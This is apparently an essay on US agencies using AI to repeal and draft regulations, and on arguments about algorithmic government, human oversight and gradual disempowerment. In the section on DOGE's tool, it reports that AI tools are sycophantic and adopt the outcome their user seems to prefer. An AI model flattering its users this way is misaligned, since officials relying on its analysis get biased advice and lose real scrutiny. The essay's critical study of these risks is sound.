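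Suppose the tool marks 40 sections as not required, and a reviewer thinks half of them should stay. She has to write three to four sentences for each section she wants to keep, or 60 to 80 in total, and then check whether parts of those 20 sections could still be deleted. Keeping a single clause takes another three to four sentences. If she agrees with all 40 deletions, she writes nothing. She could also propose rewriting a section, but DOGE described this as a last resort.

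DOGE suggested that a good reason for keeping a section would be that it is essential for "core mission functions, statutory obligations, or program integrity". A reviewer could probably count the safety of tenants as a core mission function. But the criteria explicitly make cost to business a reason for deletion, while the guide doesn't list benefit to the public as a reason for keeping a section.

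There is a reasonable argument for repealing old regulations unless someone defends them. Officials have little incentive to repeal rules that no longer do anything, so rules accumulate, and this default forces someone to look at each one. But it works only if reviewers have time to look. US courts also expect an agency to give good reasons for repealing a rule, as they do for making one. DOGE's software used reviewers' explanations in the draft it wrote for publication, so a single sentence in a spreadsheet could become part of the government's public justification.

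The model's tendencies might strengthen the default. A person familiar with the documents told FedScoop that AI tools are sycophantic, meaning they tend to adopt the outcome their user seems to prefer. Ascher describes the same tendency and recommends that agencies ask a model for substantial counterarguments before it reaches a conclusion, and that reviewers see the prompt along with the output. DOGE's hidden prompt may have included a request for counterarguments, but the nine published criteria cover only what is wrong with a regulation.

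### Automatic drafts and public comments

Once the policy staff had finished, a lawyer would upload the spreadsheet and receive a marked-up copy of the regulation and drafts of two kinds of notice. A notice of proposed rulemaking asks the public for comments before anything changes. A direct final rule, which agencies use for changes they expect to be uncontroversial, takes effect without that step unless people raise significant objections. DOGE supplied both because doing so took little extra effort. DOGE asked policy staff to recommend one of these or an interim final rule, which takes effect at once and invites comments afterwards. This decision was left to one column of the spreadsheet, even though it determines whether the public can object before the rule takes effect.

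After the comment period, the tool would group comments that made similar arguments and summarise each group. The legal team could merge groups, then select "which arguments you believe should be in the Final Rule". A few minutes later, the tool would email them a draft of that rule. Lawyers would edit the draft before submission.

Federal law requires an agency to respond to every significant comment. A model that groups comments well could help, especially when thousands of people send the same form letter, but it could miss an unusual comment. Suppose 100,000 people comment on a rule and one of them, an engineer, points out a fatal flaw. If officials check the model's summary against 500 comments chosen at random, they have a 0.5% chance of finding hers.

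Ascher thinks it is unclear whether agencies can verify such summaries without redoing all the work. He suggests running the model on comments from past rulemakings and comparing the results with the agency's own analysis, or checking whether a new summary includes comments that staff independently consider significant. The first test seems more useful for the engineer's comment, because the second works only if staff have already noticed that comment. In October 2026 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that recommends improvements to agency procedure, asked for public input for a study of how agencies process comments. Legal 500's *The Administrative Conference Of The United States Seeks Input* (2026) reports that the study will cover "algorithmic tools", though its recommendations won't be binding.

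### The hours DOGE claimed to save

In one of DOGE's slides, lawyers without the tool spend an average of 10 hours per regulatory section drafting the proposal, 10 analysing and answering more than 100,000 comments, and 10 drafting the final rule. With the tool, these steps take 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5 hours. The totals are 30 hours without the tool and 1.2 with it, a saving of 96%, or 25 times the output. But the slide lists a saving of 93% and 15 times the output.

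The explanation is probably that DOGE had another version of the slide. FedScoop gives totals of 36 and 2.4 hours, which do produce a 93% saving and 15 times the output. The extra hours may be for researching what the statute requires and selecting what to keep, which the 30-hour version counts as taking no time. The 36 hours looks more like the total for a regulation, although FedScoop presents it as the time to review the comments. The Committee to Unleash Prosperity's *AI Tool Will Help DOGE Eat Federal Regulations*, a newsletter item supporting the plan, gives 3.6 million hours for reviewing 100,000 regulations, which is also 36 hours each.

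DOGE's estimate of ten hours per section to review 100,000 comments under the old process allows about a third of a second per comment. A rule with 50 sections would get 500 hours, or 18 seconds per comment. The former Labor Department employee called DOGE's assumptions "wildly incorrect" and said that the review often took weeks, even for rules the department was trying to issue quickly. If the old process took longer than DOGE thought, the tool could save even more time than DOGE claimed, but it would also mean that DOGE didn't understand the work it was proposing to automate.

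### From recommendations to repeals

According to TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, which relays a Washington Post report, HUD used the tool to make decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections in under two weeks. One person working full time would have had a little over four minutes for each section, and ten people would have had about 44. Nobody has published the number of reviewers, so the pace is a reason to ask how carefully they looked, but it doesn't show that they were careless.

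A decision in the spreadsheet also doesn't repeal a regulation by itself. The Daily Beast's *DOGE Goons Use AI to Delete Hundreds of Federal Regulations* reported that DOGE had already deleted more than a thousand regulations, but the released documents do not show that HUD rescinded even one on the tool's advice. A source familiar with the documents told FedScoop that it was also impossible to tell from the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules. HUD didn't say whether it had deployed the tool, which is missing from its public inventory of AI uses. DOGE reportedly also used the tool to write "100% of deregulations" at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, but that figure doesn't show how many there were or how much lawyers changed them.

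Avaz's *Trampova administracija koristi alat umjetne inteligencije kako bi smanjila polovinu saveznih propisa*, a Bosnian news report based on the Post's, cites a HUD official who said the tool had misread the law in several cases where the regulation's language was correct. A person caught these errors, as is supposed to happen, but we don't know how many others reviewers missed.

The government as a whole seems to have fallen far short of DOGE's target of 100,000 regulations. Between October 2025 and early July 2026, agencies completed 752 deregulatory actions, and they planned 702 more, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Trump ramps up war on regulations with 702 cuts in pipeline*. These numbers can't be compared directly with the target, because one action can remove many sections, and they don't measure what AI contributed. A count of repeals is also a poor measure of their effects,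 since a single action, the repeal of the 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger health, accounts for most of the $1.5 trillion that the administration expects to save.

### Gemini at the Transportation Department

Writing new rules is a more ambitious use of a language model than finding old ones to delete. In January 2026 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with its own version of Google Gemini. The department regulates aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains carrying toxic chemicals, among other things.

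More than 100 employees attended a demonstration in December 2025. The presenter asked the audience for a topic, typed keywords into Gemini, and got back something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking. One employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, which is the part people have to obey. According to people who were there, the presenter said that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work and that most of the explanatory preamble to a regulation was "word salad". He wasn't very worried about invented facts, because he expected staff to catch them.

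The department did not reply to ProPublica, so the best evidence of its position is what its leaders told employees. The general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted a rule to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and said that getting a draft from Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes. According to meeting notes, he also said, "We don't even need a very good rule on XYZ," and "We want good enough."

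When officials accept a "good enough" rule on pipeline safety, they are deciding how much risk of error the public should bear. That standard might be sensible for a rule that updates the address of a regional office, but Zerzan apparently didn't distinguish between the two. An employee who spends 20 minutes on each draft could produce 24 in an eight-hour day. Somebody has to check them, and the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Trump's return, including more than 100 lawyers.

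The plan's results are unclear. One employee told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, which was still unpublished. The department called itself the "point of the spear" of a wider federal effort, but two administration technology officials doubted this, and one called it marketing. Agencies do not acknowledge using AI in particular rulemakings, so readers of the department's new rules cannot reliably tell which began as Gemini drafts.

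### Speed, old rules and staff control

Supporters argue that there is too much regulation for people to review without help. James Burnham, DOGE's former top lawyer, defended AI as a logical way to make a lot of progress in limited time. Some members of Congress want to make the practice permanent. FedScoop's *Republican lawmakers look to AI for agency rules review* (2026) describes a bill under which the White House budget office would use an AI tool every year to find redundant and outdated rules, and each agency would decide whether to act. DOGE likewise assured HUD's staff that they were "in full control" of which regulations stayed.

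There is a good case for some uses of a model, because officials can check its answers quickly. If a model flags a regulation as belonging to a programme that Congress abolished in 1994, an official can confirm this in a few minutes, whereas finding the regulation among 200,000 others could take months. An official can also check whether a rule only repeats its statute by comparing the two texts. Ascher proposes that agencies shouldn't use a model where checking its answer takes as much effort as doing the analysis from scratch. By this standard, SweetREX's eighth criterion is a good use of AI. The fifth, whether a rule's costs exceed its benefits, is a bad one, because an official has to find the costs and benefits herself to verify the answer.

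Staff control also depends on how the agency organises the work. Public Citizen's *WaPo*, a blog post with extracts from the Washington Post's report, reports that DOGE expected the automated tool to do most of the trimming, "with some staff feedback", which sounds rather different from full control. An official may also have too little time, or may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Ascher therefore thinks an agency should base the number of drafts it generates on how many its staff can properly review, whereas the Transportation Department's plan started from the speed of the machine.

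Former federal officials warn that courts may overturn agency actions connected with AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). Courts can already strike down a rule if the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, whether a person or a model made the mistake. Ascher (2026) argues in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* that an agency may also break the law if it only proofreads a model's output, even if the text contains no errors, because the agency has a duty to consider the issues itself. He calls these arguments reasonable but untested.

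The article in Notice & Comment raises another legal problem. An agency may not rely on factors that Congress didn't intend it to consider, and officials who use a commercial model cannot tell whether such a factor, like a stereotype in the training data, affected its advice. Courts can't see into an official's mind either, so they examine the process the agency followed. That approach seems workable for AI too, as long as the record includes what the model did.

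Some people who favour regulatory reform also doubt that faster drafting will help. In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, Broughel (2026), an economist who has worked at two free-market research groups, argues that agencies whose incentives stay the same may use AI to produce better-looking justifications instead of better decisions. His argument applies equally to agencies that want to add rules and those that want to repeal them. If an official has already decided what to do and a model writes a persuasive preamble in 20 minutes, she loses one of her few chances to discover that she was wrong.

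### Drafting that no one discloses

Suppose a trucking company thinks the Transportation Department let Gemini write a rule and never properly considered it. The company could ask a court to strike down the rule on that ground, but it would first have to know that the department had used Gemini. Bridget Dooling, a professor of administrative law at Ohio State University, identifies this problem in a 2026 paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). Agencies don't say which rules they drafted with AI, and readers can't reliably detect AI-written text, so the people who might sue don't know whether AI was used.

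The presumption of regularity makes this harder. Under this doctrine, courts assume that officials have done their duty properly unless someone produces good evidence that they haven't. The company therefore needs evidence before the court will examine how the rule was made, but the department holds most of it.

Dooling accepts that the public has never known who writes regulations. Agencies don't name the staff who worked on a rule, and they sometimes use contractors or wording supplied by outside interests. But Dooling thinks this secrecy was tolerable only while people could reasonably assume that agencies controlled the writing. That seems to me an accurate description of what has changed. Someone used to have to spend weeks writing a 200-page preamble, and would probably have noticed some of the rule's problems along the way. Now an agency could publish the same 200 pages without anyone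 having thought about the rule at all.

The company can still argue that the rule exceeds the statute, ignores evidence or fails to answer a significant comment, regardless of who wrote the text. Ascher advises advocates to check new rules for such errors and to demand in their comments that the department disclose any use of AI. But the company can't easily argue that no official exercised judgement. This difficulty matters most when a rule is well written and plausible but wrong in a way that a court would leave to the agency's discretion.

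Outsiders have learned about these programmes mainly from leaks and freedom-of-information requests, which are slow. Democracy Forward sued HUD and the State Department after requests dating back to March 2025 had produced no records. Its questions included how HUD used AI to propose repeals. Jacobin published the first report on the SweetREX documents, *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation*, in April 2026, long after HUD's staff had filled in the spreadsheet. Separately, records obtained by Democracy Forward confirmed that the Department of Veterans Affairs was using AI to pick out guidance documents for repeal. The department had not published the tool's name or prompts, and its chief AI officer admitted that it had very few AI experts.

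## Why might people lose the ability to question a model's decisions?

A court can order an agency to hand over a prompt or a program, but that is little help if nobody understands it. Some critics of computing think this lack of understanding is the more serious danger. They argue that people can lose the ability to question a system even when they run it themselves and have access to all of it.

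### Programs that outgrow their programmers

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, made this argument famous in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, having already set it out in the *Science* article *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972). He starts with Mathlab, an applied mathematics program that people could argue with. Unless the program had a bug, a user who disagreed with one of its answers was disagreeing with a particular mathematical theory. But many of the programs that governments relied on had no theory behind them. Teams had spent years adding one programming technique to another until the programs worked, and most of the original programmers had moved on by the time anyone used them. Weizenbaum's examples include the systems that selected targets in Vietnam.

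Weizenbaum thinks that when no one understands a program, officials decide by "rules and criteria no one knows explicitly", and nobody can safely change those rules because altering the program will probably break it. His father used to settle arguments by saying "it is written", but Weizenbaum could at least read the text, imagine the person who wrote it, and disagree with that person's values. People can't question a program patched by many teams in this way, because it has no single author whose values they could dispute.

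Weizenbaum also quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who accepted that people might eventually understand any machine they built but thought their criticism could come too late to matter. If an agency needs two years to trace why its program refuses certain claims, and claimants have 60 days to appeal, they won't get the explanation in time to use it. *What computers shouldn't do*, a University of St Andrews lecture slide about Weizenbaum's book, points out that you may know how the chess computer Deep Blue works without knowing why it made a particular move against Kasparov. Similarly, someone who has lost a benefit usually wants to know the reason for that decision, which a general account of the program may not provide.

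In *Science and the Compulsive Programmer*, an extract from the book, Weizenbaum describes the programmer as a lawgiver with more absolute authority than any emperor. Some programs can still be beyond anyone's control, because the hundredth person to work on a large program is in a very different position from one person writing a small one. Even the lone programmer may not understand the result. In a passage from the book that the blogger Natalie quotes, Weizenbaum rejects the belief that people can only program what they thoroughly understand, and he thinks programming is more often experimental.

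There is some good evidence that large programs become incomprehensible. After years of additions, even IT experts could hardly follow the Dutch child-benefit and tax programs. This fits Weizenbaum's remark that such systems can change only by growing.

But the claim that nobody can safely change these old programs seems too strong. Tax offices regularly put new rates into them. After a change, programmers can rerun thousands of old cases and look at the ones that come out differently, which catches many mistakes without anyone having to understand the whole program. A model that learns from data is even easier to replace, because the agency can train a new one, but the new model may differ from the old one in ways nobody intended or noticed.

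Benjamin Kuipers, then at MIT's AI laboratory, replied to the book in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* (Kuipers, 1976). Weizenbaum seemed worried that programmers with no understanding of theory would produce intelligent programs. Kuipers thought this very unlikely, because the problems were too hard to solve without a deep theory. Weizenbaum's worry seems more justified today, because language models do many things that researchers in 1976 would have called intelligent, and their developers can't fully explain how.

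### Estlund's argument about experts

John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) is a more careful philosophical version of the worry. It concerns legitimacy, the property a government procedure needs if it is to have a right to coerce people. Danaher borrows the structure of his argument from the political philosopher David Estlund, who asked what is wrong with "epistocracy", or rule by those who know best. The argument for epistocracy runs as follows:

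1. We can judge public decisions by their outcomes, using standards that don't depend on how the government made the decisions.
2. In any society, some people know better than the rest which decisions lead to those outcomes.
3. If there are such people, a procedure is more likely to be legitimate when they have all or most of the authority.
4. Therefore, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when an elite of experts has the authority.

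Estlund doesn't accept the conclusion. He presents it as a problem for people who judge a government mainly by its results. He thinks the procedure must also be justifiable to the people who live under it, for reasons they can understand. Experts may fail this requirement. A panel of economists might set excellent taxes by instinct without being able to explain how, or have reasons that only another economist could follow.

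Estlund had in mind a stable group of people who know best in general. Danaher, following the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, points out that the same problem arises when a group knows best about only one kind of decision, perhaps for a short time. If a model finds tax evaders more accurately than inspectors do, the argument for giving experts authority also supports deferring to the model.

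### Danaher's argument

Danaher doesn't imagine computers seizing power. His concern is that algorithms organise the information officials use, and so limit how people can take part in decisions. He also sets aside the worry that governments collect data secretly, which he treats as a matter of privacy. His argument has these steps:

1. A legitimate procedure for public decisions must allow people to participate in it and comprehend it.
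2. Increasing reliance on algorithms limits how far people can do either.
3. Therefore, reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.
4. Resisting these systems would be difficult, and would mean giving up important benefits.
5. The proposed ways of keeping people involved are each unlikely to be enough.
6. Therefore, we may get a government that achieves its aims but leaves people little chance to understand or influence it.

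(Danaher numbers only the steps that lead to the threat. The last three condense the rest of his article.)

Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse. A person stocking shelves would keep books together and sort them by subject. Amazon's software instead puts each item wherever there is space, which wastes less room and speeds up orders. The workers understand the purpose, but they can't find anything unless the software plots a route. Danaher fears that public decision-making could likewise shift from systems that are easy to follow to ones that aren't.

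Danaher says citizens must be able to examine the factors a system uses, though not in extremely fine detail. It isn't enough to tell them that the system picks out likely tax evaders. This seems about right for someone who wants to contest a decision. Consider an applicant who scores 58 when the cut-off for a hardship payment is 60. She has nothing to dispute if the office tells her only that the model measures need. But if she learns that her score was low because of her recorded income of $2,100 a month, she can reply, without seeing the model's weights, that she lost that job in March.

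The claim that algorithms limit comprehension is partly a prediction. Danaher gives secrecy and learning from data as reasons, much as Burrell did. He adds that a new algorithm is usually built on older ones, so someone who understands each one might still not understand how they work together. He claims only that these factors make comprehensible systems difficult to build. An agency that scores cases with a published list of factors and weights, like Allegheny County's, avoids much of the problem, although the scores may be less accurate.

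Understanding a model also doesn't give people the power to change its decisions. Residents of New York could have checked the arithmetic of the square-root law, but they still lost to the city in court. Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare-debt scheme, also used a simple method.

### Resisting and adapting

Danaher has two objections to resistance. The technology is already everywhere and increasingly hard to notice, so it would be difficult to remove. It also does a lot of good. For example, tax agencies are short of staff, and an algorithm can search financial records for patterns that no inspector would see. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that automation can protect minorities from the hidden biases of officials. Danaher thinks programmers may build their own biases into the software, but he agrees that careful design could make some decisions fairer.

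These are good objections to resisting all algorithms, which hardly anyone proposes, but they are much weaker against rejecting a particular one. The California study that recommended against COMPAS didn't require the state to give up databases or smart electricity grids. Danaher would also need to show that selective resistance fails, and his evidence doesn't show this.

Danaher then considers ways to keep the systems and still let people take part. The simplest is to have a person review the results, as European data-protection law already required for some decisions. He objects that nobody can meaningfully review a process that humans can't interpret. If the process is interpretable, he argues, only specialists will be able to review it, which would again mean rule by experts.

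The second half of this reply seems too hasty. People already depend on lawyers and accountants when they deal with the state, and Danaher accepts this, though he doesn't think we should cherish it. But a claimant's lawyer works for the claimant, and experts who argue against each other in front of a judge have much less power than a single group that everyone has to believe. In practice, it matters whether claimants can afford an expert of their own, and whether reviewers use their own judgement or simply accept the output, which researchers have measured.

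Danaher also considers two more speculative options. Drugs or implants might improve everyone's reasoning, an idea he defended in 2013. He now thinks modest enhancement would only bring more people to the level of today's experts, who still can't follow a process with billions of components. Citizens could also record officials with their own cameras, but a recording of a clerk reading a score from a screen doesn't show how the score was calculated.

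The last option is to give everyone their own algorithm. Danaher worried that individuals lack the large datasets that governments and companies have, that someone else would have to build the algorithm, and that its users would start deferring to it. His evidence for the last point came from chess teams of humans and computers, where top players could be a disadvantage because they second-guessed the computer too often.

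This option has become much more realistic since 2016. Anyone can now give a refusal letter to a language model and ask what it means, which law applies and how to appeal. That probably helps many people who couldn't otherwise contest a decision. But the assistant has only the letter and public sources to work from. If the office hasn't said which income figure it used, the assistant can only help the applicant ask for it. Danaher thinks the most workable solution may be to combine legal limits with enhancement. The law would allow only systems that people can review, and enhancement, which could include assistants like these, would enable more than just experts to review them. He says the legal part may be relatively easy, but he is much less sure that anyone can develop the enhancement technologies and distribute them widely in time. He fears that the systems may meanwhile grow too complex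 even for experts.

### How an office comes to depend on its model

People can also lose the ability to question a system that is easy to understand, if they can no longer manage without it. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), describes an early stage of this as "anticipatory disinvestment". When people expect a machine to take over a task, they stop paying to train humans for it, and the resulting shortage makes the machine more necessary.

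Take the benefits office, where forty caseworkers each decide 250 applications a year, 10,000 in total. After it buys the model, the office keeps four caseworkers to deal with objections. Some years later it discovers that the model wrongly refuses 300 people a year, and someone proposes switching it off. Suppose a trained caseworker can train three recruits a year but can't decide cases at the same time. If the office switches the model off, all four caseworkers spend the first year training recruits and decide nothing. In the second year, eight of the sixteen train another 24, and the other eight decide 2,000 applications. After two years the office has forty caseworkers again, but 18,000 people are still waiting for a decision.

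A manager who compares 300 wrong refusals a year with the 18,000 applications that would be delayed without the model will probably leave it on. She understands the fault, but she can no longer turn the model off easily, as she could have in the first year.

The office's records make this worse. A caseworker's file might have contained a doctor's letter and a note about a sick child, while the model needs only twelve numbers. If the office stops collecting the rest, even a fully trained caseworker can't decide an old case afresh. This partly happened at the Dutch student-grants office, where the computer's standard method began to determine which facts the staff collected. *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a study by Ronni Rosenberg and Weizenbaum, links the incomprehensibility of computers to the need to trust them, and the office would have to trust its model for much the same reason.

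An office can reduce its dependence on the model by paying to keep some caseworkers. Suppose it keeps ten and has them decide a random quarter of the applications by hand. The office could then compare their decisions with the model's. If it had to stop using the model, each of the ten could train three recruits, so the office would be back to forty caseworkers in one year, with a backlog of 10,000 applications. This is politically difficult because the ten caseworkers look like a waste of money in a normal year.

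### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues apply this idea to whole societies. They argue that governments and economies serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't function without human work. If AI does the work, people lose the influence it gave them, and their votes and purchases have less influence too. For example, a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want than one that taxes their wages.

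If the government orders forty caseworkers to enforce a cruel rule, some of them may object, talk to a journalist or find reasons not to apply it. The government has to take this into account because it needs them to carry out the rule. A model applies the rule to everyone on the first day, without these objections. Caseworkers didn't always use their freedom kindly, though, as the early Dutch student-grants office showed.

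Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses of human influence over the economy, culture and the state would reinforce each other until humans could no longer recover control, and that this could perhaps end in extinction. They think this could happen without any AI system seeking power or a sudden jump in capability. People would hand more and more over to AI because anyone who held back would lose to competitors who didn't.

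*Why do we need social singularity?*, a 2026 critique of gradual scenarios, calls for clearer mechanisms in the paper by Kulveit and colleagues and in a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It also notes that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Kulveit and colleagues do name mechanisms for the economy. For instance, companies that insist on close human oversight may be slower and more expensive than their rivals, and AI systems are easy to copy.

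But it is less clear how competition would push a benefits office to depend on models, since applicants can't take their claims to another government. The office is under pressure from budgets and backlogs, which a legislature can relieve. So the argument gives good reason to expect governments to depend more on models, but much weaker reason to think the dependence will become irreversible. The claim about a single office doesn't depend on the claim about extinction, so it shouldn't be rejected because the extinction claim sounds far-fetched.

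### Does opacity matter by itself?

In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov (2025) argues that Danaher oversimplifies the connection between opacity and legitimacy. Volkov agrees that opacity can make a government illegitimate, but only because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of obligations to the public. It is hard to see who would have a complaint if a city used an incomprehensible model to decide the order in which to sweep its streets. But if the city used the same kind of model to refuse hardship payments, an applicant might be wronged by being unable to answer the case against her.

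Volkov then argues that algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to have these obligations themselves. A minister who conceals her reasons fails in a duty to the public, but it is doubtful that a program has any duties. The standards we use for human governments therefore don't apply to algorithms with quite the same force, and people who think algocracy is illegitimate need a new argument.

This is a strong reply to someone who imagines a state that an algorithm actually governs, but it has less force against the cases described so far, in which an agency chose a model and remains in charge. An agency that must give claimants reasons still has that duty when software writes them. Volkov's first point, that critics should identify the right an opaque system violates, is still useful here because many of them don't. According to *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024), critics of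 automated decisions have mostly appealed to legitimacy without engaging with the political philosophy on it. Danaher is an exception.

### Are human reasons any clearer?

Human officials are also opaque, because people are often wrong about their own motives and good at inventing reasons after the fact. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue that critics hold models to a standard that no human meets. A loan officer may decide within seconds because an applicant is well dressed, then sincerely cite the applicant's income as the reason. A judge may decide which outcome is fair before looking for a precedent.

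We usually accept an explanation of a person's decision without asking what happened in their brain. If Mary stays at home on Saturday night, we want to hear that she spent too much last week and is saving for a house. Zerilli and colleagues think an explanation of a model's decision should be of the same kind. They support a right to an explanation, but they oppose rules that require inspectors to be able to read the model's internal workings, because such rules might exclude the most accurate models from the areas where they could do the most good. Some of the public's suspicion of models may also come from people's false belief that they understand how humans decide, an explanation that Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, attributes to the psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues.

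Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that humans may be just as opaque as models but denies that we should therefore treat them alike, because human opacity is familiar. People's hidden mental processes evolved slowly, are similar from person to person, and go wrong in ways we have had a long time to learn about. Models learn from different data, have different goals and change quickly, so they may discriminate in ways nobody thinks to look for. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard for algorithms, at least in two kinds of situation.

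Hill is probably right about new models, but the difference isn't permanent. An agency can keep a model unchanged and study it for ten years, which it can't do with its staff.

A better reason to treat officials and models differently is that people can give independent second opinions. Suppose caseworkers overlook a certain kind of error in 20% of files. If a second caseworker's mistakes are unrelated to the first's, both will miss it in only 4% of files. But if a model has the same 20% error rate, an office that answers an appeal by running it again on the same data will still miss the error in 20% of files. In practice caseworkers share training and prejudices, so the figure for two of them would be between 4% and 20%. Even so, an applicant can more easily tolerate an opaque official if she can take her case to another one.

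### What administrative law requires

*Regulating by Robot*, by Coglianese and Lehr (2017), examines four legal objections to US agencies' use of models that nobody can fully explain. Using such a model might unlawfully delegate the government's power, deny people a fair procedure, discriminate against them, or breach the duty to give reasons. Coglianese and Lehr conclude that machine learning can "comfortably fit" within all four doctrines if people understand the technology properly and agencies use it responsibly.

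In a later article, *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2018), Coglianese and Lehr argue that an agency can satisfy legal demands for transparency by explaining an algorithm's purpose, its design and how it basically works. They differ most here from Danaher, who would call such an explanation too coarse. The applicant with a score of 58 could receive an excellent account of the model's purpose and design, enough to meet the legal standard as Coglianese and Lehr describe it, and still have nothing to contest, because she wouldn't know that the office has the wrong income for her.

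They don't claim that a lawful system is always good. In a summary for an Oxford law blog, they say that agencies should keep ways for officials to engage with people empathically. But they think models could improve on the present system. In *Assessing Automated Administration*, Coglianese and Lai point out that errors in human judgement have sometimes led to major tragedies. In *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, Coglianese (2021) suggests that algorithms might be more faithful agents of democratic institutions than people are, because someone has to specify a model's objective mathematically, while a clerk may quietly pursue his own aims.

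That seems plausible where the legislature has a clear objective. When it has only told an agency to be efficient or fair, a designer has to choose the objective, and the model will then optimise for the designer's choice. Agencies also don't always do what the law requires. An essay excerpted by The Living Library argues that they already fall well short of due process and are rushing to automate anyway, with techniques that are harder to scrutinise than older statistical models.

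### Rerunning the data

The best reply to the whole argument may be that people can find a model's mistakes without understanding its internal workings. For example, a famous 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined an algorithm that helped choose patients for extra care. The algorithm used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for need, and the study showed that this proxy was biased against Black patients.

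For example, one patient might receive $10,000 of treatment a year while another, who is equally ill, receives only $6,000 because she finds it harder to get to a doctor. A model that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the first patient higher. If the programme admits only patients whose predicted cost is above $8,000, it will turn away the second patient, who was already getting less care.

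An auditor who checked only whether the model predicted costs accurately would find nothing wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues exposed the problem by comparing the health of patients with the same score. This comparison doesn't require interpreting the model's weights.

A workforce would be much harder to audit than a model. An auditor who suspected that forty nurses were underestimating the needs of some patients could read their old decisions, but each nurse would have seen different patients, and any notes would give only the reasons the nurses were aware of. If the auditor asked them to assess 10,000 test files, they would get tired, and they might be more careful because someone was watching. A model can process the same files overnight, and the auditor can then change one fact in every file and run the model again.

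But the researchers needed access to the scores and the patients' health data, and they had to know that the model was predicting cost. A patient who had been turned away would have known only about her own case, which might have looked reasonable. So the study is good evidence that the right people can audit a model when they have the data, but it doesn't show that a patient could have contested her score.

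### What would show that people have lost the ability

People can only lose an ability they once had, so the evidence has to include a comparison with the old system. An office could have independent caseworkers decide a random sample of cases again, both before and after it adopts a model, to estimate how many people it wrongly refuses and how many of those mistakes get corrected. If it wrongly refuses 500 people a year in both periods, but corrects 100 of the mistakes before and only 40 after, the correction rate has fallen from 20% to 8%. A drop in appeals wouldn't be enough evidence, because the model might be making fewer mistakes.

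To test Weizenbaum's claim, an agency could give its own experts full access to a program and plenty of time. They would try to predict its results for a few hundred new cases and then make one small change to its rules. If they failed, the program would be too complex for them to understand. If outside experts fail at first but succeed once a court orders the agency to disclose the program, the problem is secrecy, which is easier to fix.

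Danaher and Zerilli's disagreement is also partly testable. Researchers could plant errors in realistic case files, then give one group of volunteers the best available explanation of a model's decision and another group a caseworker's letter. If both groups found equally few errors, Zerilli and colleagues would be right that critics ask more of models than of people. If the group given the letter found many more, Danaher would have a much stronger case.

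An agency would show its dependence on a model if it knew about a serious fault but kept the system running because it had no other way to do the work. It could test for this in advance by switching the model off for a week. Gradual disempowerment would require broader evidence that people were losing influence over many institutions at once and failing to regain it through elections, strikes or lawsuits. If a government scraps a system and hires people to do the work again, that is evidence against gradual disempowerment.

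## Do officials who review a model's output catch its mistakes?

Agencies often respond to concerns about a model by promising that an official will review its output. This helps only if the official notices when the model is wrong. Long before agencies bought such models, psychologists had reasons to doubt that people would notice.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. A designer who thinks human operators are unreliable automates as much as he can and leaves the operators with the tasks he couldn't work out how to automate. The operators also have to watch the automatic system and take over if it fails. Bainbridge thought automation made both jobs harder.

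When an operator takes over from a machine, something has probably gone wrong, so she needs more skill than usual. But she has had little practice, because the machine normally does the work. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the plant was doing, and someone who has only been watching doesn't have that feel when the alarm goes off. Even highly motivated people can't closely watch a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

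Bainbridge found a more serious irony in asking operators to check a computer's decisions, a job she called "an impossible task". A company installs the computer because it makes better decisions than the operators do, so it is unclear how they are supposed to know which ones to accept.

That claim is too strong for most offices, where a caseworker can usually take an hour over a file or telephone the applicant. She may learn something the model doesn't know, such as that the applicant lost her job in March. But a plant has alarms, and the office has none for a wrongly refused payment, so the caseworker may never find out about the mistake. Bainbridge also mentions a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who used to run them by hand. The same could happen in the benefits office that kept four of its forty caseworkers. Those four learned the job when the office's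 staff decided every case, but their successors will see only the cases where someone objects.

She recommended that operators practice, either at the real controls for a short part of each shift or on a simulator. She thought operators of the most successful automated systems might need the most training, because they so rarely have to do anything.

### Polish clerks and the unemployment profiles

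Poland's job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. Part of the data came from a computer-based interview. According to HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, some interview questions sounded open but had fixed answers. For example, clerks had to choose one of 22 options to describe a person's main obstacle to finding work. The algorithm put 2% of the unemployed in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

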